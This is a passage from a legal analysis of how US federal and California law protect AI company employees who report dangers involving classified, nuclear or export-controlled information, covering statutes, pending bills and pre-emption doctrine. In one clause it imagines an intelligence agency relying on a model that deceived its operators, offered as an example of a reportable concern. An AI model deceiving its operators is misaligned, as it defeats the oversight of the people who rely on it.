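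Cleared recipients can also do more with the evidence. A lawyer in the California Attorney General's office who opens a weapon design probably can't tell whether it would work, and can't lawfully show it to most of the people who could tell. A weapons specialist at the Energy Department can judge it the same day. If the employee has to contact an intake office first, its staff can tell her what kind of secret she has.

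In return for protection, the whistleblower gives up her choice of recipient. If the few officials who may see her evidence ignore it, or are themselves the subject of the complaint, she cannot lawfully take it to anyone else. The case for limiting reports to cleared recipients therefore depends heavily on how well these channels work in practice.

### Existing federal channels

Congress has passed several laws that protect contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to the federal government. It did not write these laws for AI companies, but some AI company employees can use them.

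| Law | Who can use it at an AI company | Who may receive the report | Remedy for reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent-concern procedure, 50 U.S.C. 3033(k)(5) | Staff of a contractor to the intelligence agencies | The intelligence community's inspector general, then the congressional intelligence committees | None of its own |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | The same staff | Intelligence officials, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | Enforcement within the executive branch |
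| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Staff with security clearances | Agency heads, inspectors general and others on its list | Review of the clearance decision, and up to $300,000 in damages |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Staff of Defense Department and NASA contractors | Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and others | Reinstatement, back pay and damages, with a right to sue |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Staff of most other federal contractors | Much the same list | Much the same |
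| Energy Department programme, 10 U.S.C. 6242 (formerly 42 U.S.C. 7239) | Contractors' staff who work on the department's defence activities | Its inspector general, the FBI, and members and cleared staff of oversight committees | An order from the Energy Secretary to the contractor |

### The urgent-concern procedure

The urgent-concern procedure gives staff a fixed route for taking classified complaints to Congress:

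1. The employee takes the complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Under a parallel procedure in the U.S. Code, staff of the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other defence intelligence agencies, and of their contractors, can go to the Defense Department's inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*.
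3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. She must first notify the Director, through the inspector general, and follow the Director's instructions on handling the information securely.

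An urgent concern is, roughly, a serious abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal for reporting one. Disagreements about policy do not count. An engineer whose company supplies the NSA could report that the agency was relying on a model that deceived its operators. She probably couldn't use the procedure to report that the company's consumer chatbot gave instructions for growing a pathogen, because that doesn't involve an intelligence activity.

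If her employer or the agency punishes her, she has to rely on the next two laws in the table. Section 3234 forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' staff who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress left enforcement to the President and did not expressly let the employee sue over a dismissal. Section 3341(j) forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation. If she works on classified projects, losing the clearance can end her job even if her company wants to keep her. Courts have little power to help her in a clearance dispute.

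Both sections protect only a "lawful disclosure". That limit is easier to satisfy here than the similar one in the federal bill, because the listed recipients can generally receive classified information and an employee who follows the procedure has made a lawful disclosure. This supports the case for cleared recipients, since requiring a disclosure to be lawful is much less of an obstacle when Congress also provides a lawful way to report the secret.

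### Defence and civilian contractors

The two general contractor statutes are more likely to protect AI company staff. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Section 4701 would normally cover staff of a company with such an agreement. Section 4712 covers staff of contractors to most civilian agencies. Both sections also cover subcontractors' staff, so they may protect staff of an AI company that supplies a model through another firm.

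Besides Congress, inspectors general and law enforcement agencies, employees may report to the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal agencies for Congress), the officials who manage the contract, a court or grand jury, and company managers responsible for dealing with misconduct. An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to grant or deny relief. If the agency denies relief or makes no decision within 210 days of the complaint, the employee may sue the company and ask for a jury.

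Section 4712 protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and of breaches of law related to a federal contract. It is unclear whether the danger must also relate to the contract. The text does not state that requirement, so an employee could argue that it protects a report about a model her company never sold to the government. An employer would answer that Congress was concerned with government contracting. Representative Eric Burlison described a recent bill to amend the statute in those narrower terms, referring to dangers "related to a contract or grant" (Congressional Record, 2026).

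Neither law requires recipients of reports to hold security clearances, and procurement regulations have stated that section 4712 gives no right to disclose classified information beyond what other laws allow. But neither law limits its protection to lawful acts. A contractor's employee who gave Restricted Data to an official with no authority to receive it could therefore argue that the company may not dismiss her for the report, even if a prosecutor may charge her. The company would reply that it dismissed her for the security breach.

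Section 4712 does not apply to disclosures by an intelligence contractor's employee that relate to an agency's intelligence activities or concern something she discovered while working for the agency. For those disclosures, she has only section 3234, which gives her no clear right to sue.

### S. 4631, the contractor whistleblower bill

A bill before Congress would close that gap. The Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, on 21 May 2026. The bill would repeal the exclusions for intelligence work in both contractor statutes (Congressional Record, 2026). It would also protect staff who refuse an order that would require them to break the law on a contract, and former staff who reported before leaving. Federal officials could face discipline for asking a contractor to retaliate. After the Senate passed an earlier version in April, Senator Gary Peters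 argued that loopholes had let officials do this without accountability (Congressional Record, 2026).

The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. According to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, the main difference is that the House bill does not cover intelligence contractors.

The House took up the Senate's bill on 30 November. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) listed it "as amended", so the Senate will have to approve the changes if the House passes that version. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the chair judged that the ayes had won a voice vote. Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, and the question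 was postponed. The House had not held a recorded vote by 1 December.

The Senate's version would help an AI employee on an NSA project more than the House's would, because she could complain to an inspector general under section 4712 and eventually sue. But the bill would not change who may lawfully receive classified information. It would protect her job if she reported to any member of Congress or a responsible company manager, even though some of them might have no right to see the classified details. To avoid prosecution, she would still have to give those details only to someone cleared to receive them.

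### The Energy Department programme

The Energy Department programme is the closest existing model for a report containing Restricted Data. Congress created it in 1999, and it is now section 6242 of Title 10, *Whistleblower Protection Program*. The section protects disclosures of "classified or other information", including to the department's inspector general and the FBI. Congressional staff may receive the information only if they have the right clearance, and the Energy Secretary can authorize other parts of the government to receive it.

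The employee must get help from the inspector general's office before disclosing anything. The office must tell her who may receive the information and how to protect it, take steps to protect her identity, and coordinate with any agency the information came from. This advice would largely solve the problem in the fifth test case, where the employee does not know who will open her message or whether her system is secure. It would also help her against a charge under section 2277, because if she followed it, she would have had little reason to think the recipient lacked authority.

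If she suffers a reprisal, she can complain to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals. The office dismisses frivolous complaints and investigates the rest. If the Secretary finds a reprisal, he or she must order the contractor to remedy it, and can ask a federal court to enforce the order and award damages. The employee has no express right to sue.

The Department of Energy put the programme into effect with rules on handling the information, which it issued in January 2001 and made final that October in its *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001). According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the purpose and scope of this part?*, the rules were still in force in December 2025. Their definition of classified information expressly includes Restricted Data, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *What definitions apply to this part?* (2013)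 extends "contractor" to businesses "at any tier", which would include subcontractors.

The programme has an unpromising history, however. Joseph Carson, a safety engineer at the department, filed the first complaint in March 2000. He said officials had denied him a post in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because he had made disclosures about a senior colleague. The hearings office dismissed the complaint as frivolous three months later. In the Department of Energy's *Decision and Order* (2000), the office's director relied on a congressional report on the legislation to conclude that the law covered only information "relating to the protection of classified information", a phrase that is not in the statute.

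Carson's case was a weak test of the law. Some of the events predated the statute, and he had written that his work almost never involved classified information. A better complaint might persuade the office to drop its narrow reading. An AI employee might even succeed under that reading, since letting a model give weapon designs to its users is arguably a failure to protect classified information. It is unclear whether anyone has since won relief under the programme. The office must report its investigations to the Armed Services committees every year, but Congress did not require it to publish those reports.

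The bigger problem for an AI employee is that the protected subjects do not include danger to public health or safety. She must reasonably believe that her information is direct and specific evidence of a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress. If her company's model can design a nuclear weapon but nobody has broken a rule in building or releasing it, her report may not be protected.

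### AI staff whom the federal channels miss

Whether the laws in the table cover an employee depends mostly on what the employer sells to the government. SB 53 applies to developers that train very large models, whoever their customers are. A company that sells only to consumers and businesses, and has no federal contract or grant, could therefore have many employees covered by SB 53 and none covered by the laws in the table.

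An employee there can still call the FBI or the Energy Department's inspector general, and SB 53 could protect her from her employer because both are federal authorities. But the Energy Department programme would not entitle her to help with security, and no law in the table would give her a federal remedy. Her one advantage is that section 2277, which applies to contractors' staff, probably does not apply to her, so a prosecutor would have to meet the stricter conditions of section 2274.

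A federal contract doesn't solve the problem for everyone. An AI company might have one team helping the Energy Department maintain nuclear weapons and another testing its commercial models for dangerous knowledge. Restricted Data is most likely to turn up unexpectedly in the testing team's work. Yet the programme covers only staff "engaged in the defense activities of the Department", so it may protect the weapons team but not the testing team.

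Staff can also lose protection when the contract ends. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, an order the company challenged in court. Whether staff have a federal remedy for reprisals could therefore depend on their company's dispute with the government.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473) would invite anyone, including people who are not US citizens, to report breaches of the EAR to the Commerce Department through a channel that does not depend on contracts. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote on 20 May 2026, and its text is in the Congressional Record (2026). The House does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

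The bill would give Commerce 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, including through a lawyer. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The bill is mainly about smuggled AI chips, but it covers any breach of the export regulations or of orders or licences issued under the same law. If Commerce again restricted foreign access to an AI model by letter, as it did to Anthropic's in June, an employee could use this channel to report that her company was ignoring the order.

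The protection against reprisals has two weaknesses. First, it covers only "a lawful act", which raises the same difficulty as the federal bill. Second, the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to Commerce. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a similar definition in the Dodd-Frank Act excluded an employee who had complained only inside his company. An employee dismissed before she contacts Commerce could lose for the same reason, even though the bill lists reports to the employer as protected acts.

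The bill treats illegally obtained information more oddly. Commerce generally could not pay for information that someone got by breaking criminal law, or for information that certain compliance staff and auditors got through their jobs. Three exceptions lift both bars:

- the whistleblower reasonably believed that telling Commerce was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm;
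- the whistleblower reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation;
- at least 120 days had passed since the whistleblower gave the information to a supervisor or to a senior legal, compliance or audit officer.

On a literal reading, someone who hacked into a company's files could collect an award after telling a supervisor and waiting four months. This may be a drafting error, because the SEC's reward rules have similar exceptions that apply to compliance staff and auditors but not to people who broke criminal law. The exceptions also don't apply to the lawful-act limit, and an award does not give immunity, so a whistleblower could receive a large payment and still face dismissal and prosecution.

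The bill shows that a reporting channel can be open to every employee and still send reports to the right agency. But export-controlled information is the easiest kind of secret to handle this way, because most US officials can already receive export-controlled technology, and a report about smuggled chips usually needs shipping records more than technical data. The bill would not protect a report about a dangerous model unless someone had also broken export law.

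### When officials withheld complaints from Congress

The best-known urgent-concern complaint was held up at the third step. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire should have forwarded it within seven days. Instead he consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern because the President's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

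Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee on 9 September that the complaint existed. The committee received it on 25 September, after a subpoena and intense public pressure. This was 44 days after the officer had filed it, while the statutory steps allow at most 21. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

Defenders of the system can reply that it worked in the end, since Congress received the complaint and the officer did not have to leak it. Congress has also addressed the legal dispute behind the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) explains that a 2022 law gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is an urgent concern. A Director who disagrees can no longer use Maguire's argument.

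The 2022 law did not fix the fourth step, and a later complaint was delayed there. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Congress had still not received a complaint that an intelligence employee had filed the previous May about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. The inspector general's office had found some of the allegations not credible and had been unable to determine whether others were. The employee could still go to the committees, but only with security instructions from the Director, the subject of the complaint.

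Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said she had not learned until December that she needed to issue instructions. Congressional leaders saw a redacted version of the complaint in February, about nine months after the filing. Congress lost little by waiting if the allegations were as weak as her office maintained, but a serious complaint would have been delayed just as long. An AI employee trying to stop a release could not wait that long.

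These two cases show that the procedure's deadlines are hard to enforce. Congress did not let employees ask a court to review officials' actions under the procedure, so a complainant whose report stalls depends on politicians and the press to get it moving. The cases don't show how often the procedure fails, because complaints that go smoothly rarely make the news.

### How often employees win reprisal claims

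The figures on reprisals are more discouraging. In 2018, the *Daily Beast* reported on an unpublished internal review of 190 retaliation claims at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found for the employee in only one case, which took 742 days. One success in 190 is hard to explain, even if a low rate is to be expected because, as defenders would say, many complaints are weak and some people allege retaliation to protect themselves from ordinary discipline.

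In 2016 the GAO found that the Energy Department had issued contractors only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years, and had relied heavily on contractors' own assessments of whether staff felt free to raise concerns. Later that year the department amended its rules to make clear that it could fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. It also has a broader complaints process for contractor staff, which is separate from the classified programme and covers disclosures about public health and safety, among other things. The department's *Decision and Order* page lists several employees who lost under that process, but the list is too short to establish a success rate and leaves out cases that settled.

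Contractors' staff seem to know that their position is weak. During the House debate on H.R. 5578, Burlison cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that inadequate protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. This is a reason to strengthen the remedies, as the bill's supporters argue. But the law can strongly protect employees from dismissal and still limit who may receive a secret, so the finding doesn't count against cleared channels. The contractor statutes already let employees sue.

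### The independence of inspectors general

Almost every channel in this field relies on inspectors general, and the President can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen, including those of the Defense and Energy Departments. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by removing eight of them without proper notice to Congress, but declined to reinstate them. According to Bureaucracy Times, a Senate committee was due to consider nominees for four inspector general posts, including those at the Interior and Education Departments, on 1 December 2026. *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the House passed an anti-fraud bill in June, and that many Democrats opposed it because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general.

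This matters especially to an AI company's employee, because senior officials may not welcome her report if the government itself uses the dangerous model or has publicly backed the company that makes it. Defenders can answer that an inspector general's career staff usually stay when the head of the office changes, and that employees can also report to the FBI and congressional committees. The point about other routes is fairly strong under the Energy Department programme, which lets an employee take classified information to any listed recipient after getting security advice. It is weaker under the urgent-concern procedure, where the Director controls the last step.

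Cleared recipients may also lack the power to act on a warning about a private company. The Energy Department's inspector general can investigate the department's programmes and contractors, and may know whom to call about a workable weapon design, but has no general authority to make an AI company withdraw a model. For many AI dangers, cleared channels therefore do not yet offer the benefit their supporters claim, which is that the warning reaches someone who can act. Congress would have to give some agency the job of acting on these warnings, or at least require the first recipient to pass the report quickly to officials who could use it.

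The restriction is easier to defend if it applies only to the secret itself. An employee could send the weapon design to a cleared recipient and a warning without technical detail to the California Attorney General, as in the first test case. If the federal office did nothing, state officials would still know about the danger and could press the federal government to respond, so one federal official could no longer suppress the whole complaint.

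## Whether federal law overrides California's protections

An employee who sends the secret to a cleared federal official and only a warning to California breaks no federal rule, and SB 53 protects both reports. On its face, SB 53 also protects an employee who loses her job for sending California the secret itself, because its whistleblower section, unlike the federal bill, does not limit protection to lawful acts. Her employer would argue that federal law overrides the state statute. That argument is strong for Restricted Data and classified information, but weak for most export-controlled technology.

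### SB 53's savings clauses

In section 5 of SB 53, the California Legislature set out how the act relates to other law. Three of its provisions matter here:

- the act does not "relieve any party from any duties or obligations imposed under other law";
- it does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer;
- it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

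The first provision rules out any defence to a federal charge. "Any party" includes the employee, so section 2277 of the Atomic Energy Act still applies to her if she sends a nuclear weapon design to the state.

It is less clear whether the same provision helps her employer. A company could argue that SB 53 leaves intact its federal duty to protect secrets, and therefore its right to dismiss someone who discloses them. But federal rules seldom require a company to dismiss anyone, and the graduated discipline that contractors must apply to security breaches can be as light as a reprimand. Section 5 also requires courts to construe SB 53 liberally, which favours the employee.

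The federal bill had been public for four months when the Governor signed SB 53, so the Legislature could have added the word "lawful" to section 1107.1. The company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her for "legitimate, independent reasons", and it would argue that it was punishing a security breach. But the breach and the report are the same act. The company would have a better case if it could show separate misconduct, such as her copying thousands of files that she never sent to anyone.

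Whether her claim against the company survives depends mainly on pre-emption.

### Express, field and conflict pre-emption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject. It can also occupy a field, by regulating it so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. Federal law also overrides a state law that conflicts with it, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law seriously obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

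Employers cannot currently rely on express pre-emption, because the Atomic Energy Act, the Espionage Act and the Export Control Reform Act contain no clause that displaces state whistleblower law. Congress did consider state law when it wrote the Export Control Reform Act, which expressly pre-empts state rules on foreign boycotts (50 U.S.C. 4842), but it included no similar clause about employees who disclose technology.

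For field and conflict pre-emption, judges often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law on subjects the states have long governed. States have long governed employment, but not national secrets. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about oil tankers, the Supreme Court declined to apply the presumption where the federal government had long had a significant presence. The employee would therefore describe section 1107.1 as a law about dismissal, and her employer would describe it as a law about who may see secrets. The description the judge accepts could affect whether the presumption applies.

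### Nuclear workers and state law

The employee's best precedent is *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to her managers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. To make her point, she left uranium contamination on a work table and marked it with red tape. General Electric charged her with knowingly failing to clean it up and later dismissed her. The Labor Department rejected her federal complaint because she filed it too late, so she sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

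The Supreme Court unanimously let her sue. It accepted that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, but held that a state law falls within that field only if it has a direct and substantial effect on safety decisions by those who build or run nuclear facilities. Suits like hers might influence those decisions by making retaliation more expensive, but the Court thought the effect too remote.

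General Electric also relied on the clause in the nuclear whistleblower statute that denies a remedy to employees who deliberately cause a violation. The Court replied that the clause's text limits only the federal remedy. Even if Congress had wanted state law to follow the same rule, only deliberate violators would lose their state claims, and an administrative law judge had found that English was not one. The Court thus did not decide whether an employee who knowingly sends Restricted Data to someone not authorized to receive it can bring a state claim. In 1992 Congress added that the nuclear whistleblower section does not diminish employees' rights under state law. This helps such an employee, but it applies only to that section, not to the ban on disclosing Restricted Data.

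In two other decisions, the Supreme Court allowed state law to operate alongside federal control of nuclear matters. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium from an Oklahoma plant, had won $10 million in punitive damages under state law. The Court ruled five to four that federal law did not bar such an award, because Congress had assumed that injured people could still sue under state law. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court voted six to three to uphold Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a lead opinion that only two other justices joined, refused to infer pre-emption from federal purposes that Congress had not put into the text, or to search for the state legislators' hidden motives.

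### Why the safety cases may not extend to secrets

These cases concerned safety, injury and mining, and none involved secret information. In *English*, state and federal law both encouraged workers to report spills. But if California compensated an employee who lost her job after sending a weapon design to an uncleared lawyer, it would be rewarding conduct that section 2277 forbids. An employer could argue that such compensation is an obstacle to federal law, which English's claim was not.

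*Silkwood* is even harder to extend. State courts had compensated injured people long before nuclear reactors existed, and Congress legislated with that in mind, but states have no comparable tradition of deciding who may see nuclear secrets. Congress assigned that decision to the federal government, and the Supreme Court has treated access to classified information in its security clearance cases as largely a matter for the executive branch.

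The employee could reasonably reply that an award of damages does not give anyone access to a secret, and that prosecutors remain free to charge her. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that federal immigration law did not stop Kansas from prosecuting unauthorised workers who used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. The possibility that state prosecutions might upset federal enforcement priorities was not enough to override state law. However, Kansas was punishing conduct that federal law also disapproved of, while section 1107.1 would protect the person who broke the federal rule.

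A dispute over telephone records is more relevant. After newspapers reported that phone companies had given customer records to the National Security Agency, officials in several states began to investigate the companies, and the federal government sued to stop them. In 2007 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to hold that the Supremacy Clause barred the investigations outright, though he left open how far state secrets might limit them. The next year Congress expressly forbade states to investigate or penalise companies for allegedly helping intelligence agencies (50 U.S.C. 1885b), and in 2009 the judge applied that law to end the investigations. State law can therefore survive for a time, even on a highly classified subject, if Congress has not expressly pre-empted it. But these states were seeking information, and the dispute did not involve a state law protecting someone who had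 already disclosed it.

A court would probably hold that federal secrecy law displaces section 1107.1 only in part, most likely by preventing California from holding a company liable for dismissing an employee because she knowingly gave Restricted Data or classified information to an unauthorised person. Under that ruling, the employee in the fourth test case, who sends the weapon design to the California Attorney General, would lose any claim based on sending the design. She might keep a claim based on the warning she sent with it, if she could show that the warning contributed to her dismissal.

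### Export controls and foreign affairs

Export controls are partly a tool of foreign policy, an area where states have little power. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and let the President adjust them, so a fixed state penalty weakened his bargaining position.

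*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) poses a greater problem for SB 53 because it involved a California disclosure law. The state had required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The President had reached agreements with European governments that favoured a voluntary process run by an international commission. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal policy overrode California's law. An employer could argue that the federal government likewise prefers its own channels for reports about controlled technology, and that California may not add another.

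That comparison is limited because Massachusetts and California were trying to influence how companies dealt with foreign countries or with wrongs committed abroad. Section 1107.1 governs how a company treats its own staff, whatever countries it deals with. Protecting employees from retaliation is a traditional state responsibility, which matters in the Ninth Circuit. Its full court struck down another California insurance law in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), partly because the state had no serious claim to be exercising such a responsibility.

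SB 53 also does not obstruct federal export law in most cases, because a report to the Attorney General's office is usually not an export. A conflict arises only if the report is an unlicensed export, for example because the lawyer who receives it is a foreign person. If the whistleblower knew this, her employer could fairly argue that a state remedy would undermine the licensing system, but the argument is much weaker if she made an honest mistake about the lawyer's nationality, because Congress did not make that mistake a crime.

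### Company policies that keep secrets inside

The sharpest conflict can arise before anyone reports anything. Section 1107.1 forbids a developer from adopting or enforcing a policy that "prevents" a covered employee from giving the Attorney General information about a catastrophic danger. But a company that holds controlled material must keep it from unauthorised people, and almost every company does so through a policy.

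Suppose a company's policy forbids any controlled file from leaving the company without the export office's approval. For technology under the EAR, this policy is stricter than federal law. The company could obey both federal law and SB 53 by forbidding only transfers that need a licence, and by telling staff how to encrypt a file and check who will receive it. So federal law does not excuse the policy, and SB 53 probably forbids it where it blocks a protected report.

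For classified information and Restricted Data, the company has much less room to comply with both state and federal law. A company that must safeguard classified material under a federal contract cannot adopt a policy that lets staff send it to a state lawyer who has no authority to receive it. California also could not answer that the company should stop holding such material, because the Supreme Court held in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) that a drug maker did not have to leave the market to escape conflicting state and federal duties.

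A related rule matters for SB 53's quarterly reports to directors. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that federal law pre-empted a state duty to strengthen the warning labels on generic drugs, because the manufacturers could not do so without help from the federal drug regulator. An AI company could likewise argue that California may not require it to show controlled technology to a foreign director, since only Commerce can license the release. It would lose that argument if a summary without technical detail satisfies SB 53, because it can write one without permission.

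A company could try to satisfy both laws with a policy that lets employees tell the Attorney General about any danger at any time, but requires them to send classified details and Restricted Data only to a named federal office with the right clearance. Under a literal reading of SB 53, this policy still "prevents" employees from giving some information to the state. But it leaves them free to disclose the danger itself, and the federal office is also one of SB 53's recipients. A court would probably accept the policy, if only because federal law would pre-empt a stricter reading of SB 53.

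A company could also use such a policy to silence people. In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the contractor KBR $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matters with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC's rule forbids companies to "impede" reports, which is broader than SB 53's "prevents". Still, an AI company would take a similar risk if it made staff ask its lawyers before contacting the Attorney General, or if it marked every safety test as controlled regardless of its contents. A policy is easier to defend if it covers only material that federal law restricts and lets employees use the federal route without telling the company.

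SB 53 does not affect Standard Form 312, the non-disclosure agreement that people with security clearances sign with the US government. Section 1107.1 restricts the contracts that a developer makes, and the developer is not a party to that form. The developer could not justify a broader agreement of its own on the grounds that SB 53 does not mention the form.

### Limits on regulating federal contractors

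States may not regulate the federal government or discriminate against it or those it deals with. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Washington* (2022). Washington State had made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to win workers' compensation for illness, but had not done so for comparable state or private workers. The Court unanimously held that the law discriminated against the federal government and its contractors by imposing costs on them that others did not bear.

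SB 53 avoids this defect because it applies to every frontier developer, with or without a federal contract, and states can generally apply neutral laws to federal contractors. A contractor would have a stronger argument under *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California ban on private immigration detention because it would have let the state override a federal agency's decisions. By analogy, if a federal agency demanded that a company remove an employee from a classified project, a California court probably could not order the company to put her back on it, but it could award her damages or order the company to give her other work.

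The Legislature exempted cases where SB 53 "strictly" conflicts with a federal contract, which the Constitution did not require it to do. "Strictly" suggests that the exemption applies only when a company cannot obey both the contract and SB 53. The exemption could still be wide. The Defense Department has long used a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, that bars a contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the contract without approval, with a few exceptions. If a company built a dangerous model for the department, it could argue that the clause strictly conflicts with an employee's right to warn the Attorney General, even if the warning contains no secrets. The employee would answer that the clause restricts releases by the contractor, not reports of wrongdoing by its staff.

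The exemption covers only contracts between a federal body and a frontier developer. An AI company that supplies a model as a subcontractor would have to rely on ordinary pre-emption instead.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk keeps many of the most sensitive projects out of the conflict, because it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If an employee's only concern is that the military is lawfully using her company's model to design weapons, section 1107.1 does not protect her report, whether or not it contains secrets.

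### The executive order and challenges in court

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws without a federal statute. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the US Attorney General to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

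An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the statute. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument against the order from the start. He is right about the order's direct effect, though a state might still weaken a law to keep its federal money.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would impliedly pre-empt laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. But the Supreme Court held in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019) that an agency can pre-empt state law only by using authority that Congress gave it, and a policy statement ordinarily has no binding force. The FTC's theory also has little to do with whistleblowers, since no FTC rule gives a company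 the right to retaliate against them.

Colorado has come closest to producing a court ruling. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court ruled on the suits. California's SB 53 does not appear to have faced a similar suit by early December.

If the Justice Department sued California, the whistleblower section would probably not be the main target. Companies often challenge transparency rules as compelled speech, but a ban on retaliation doesn't require anyone to speak. An argument based on interstate commerce would have to overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the producers were in other states. And because SB 53 is severable,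 section 1107.1 could stand even if a judge struck down the transparency chapter.

### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft

Congress, unlike the President, could override state law. Section 121 of the June 2026 U.S. House draft would stop states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect laws "of general applicability", common-law remedies, or laws on what happens after a developer deploys a model.

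Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would remain in force, because it does not mention AI and imposes the same duties on hospitals and AI laboratories.

Section 1107.1 doesn't qualify for that exception, because it binds only frontier developers. But it may still fall outside section 121, which covers only laws that regulate "development". The draft defines this as a developer's acts "with respect to" a model before deployment, such as training it, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Dismissing a safety tester isn't such an act. The employee could argue that California regulates how the company treats its staff and leaves it free to train whatever it likes.

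Her employer would point to section 121's stated purpose of pre-empting state rules "specifically targeting" model development. Section 1107.1 is part of a law on frontier models and protects the people who assess their risks. The sponsors seem to share the employer's view. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Representative Lori Trahan's office listed California's frontier safety law among those the draft would "federalize". The document also described whistleblower standards as better handled at the federal level. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could pre-empt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them.

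The draft may be better read as overriding California's protections for some reports but not others. A report about a model already on sale concerns activity after deployment, which states could still regulate. A report that managers are about to release an unsafe model concerns the decision to deploy, which the draft counts as development, so section 1107.1 would be most at risk there. That would be perverse, because a warning is most useful before release. For this purpose, the draft defines deploying a model as making it "available for use" and doesn't require that anyone outside the company be able to use it. An employee could therefore argue that a model her colleagues already use at work has been deployed.

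If federal law overrode section 1107.1, employees would still have a claim under California's common-law exception, which lets them sue over a dismissal that violates an important public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court found such a policy in federal aviation safety rules. The employee in that case had complained that his company was shipping defective aircraft parts. An employee of an AI company could make the same argument if Congress or an agency adopted safety rules for models. Without such rules, she would struggle to identify a policy that the company had violated.

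### The FRONTIER Act

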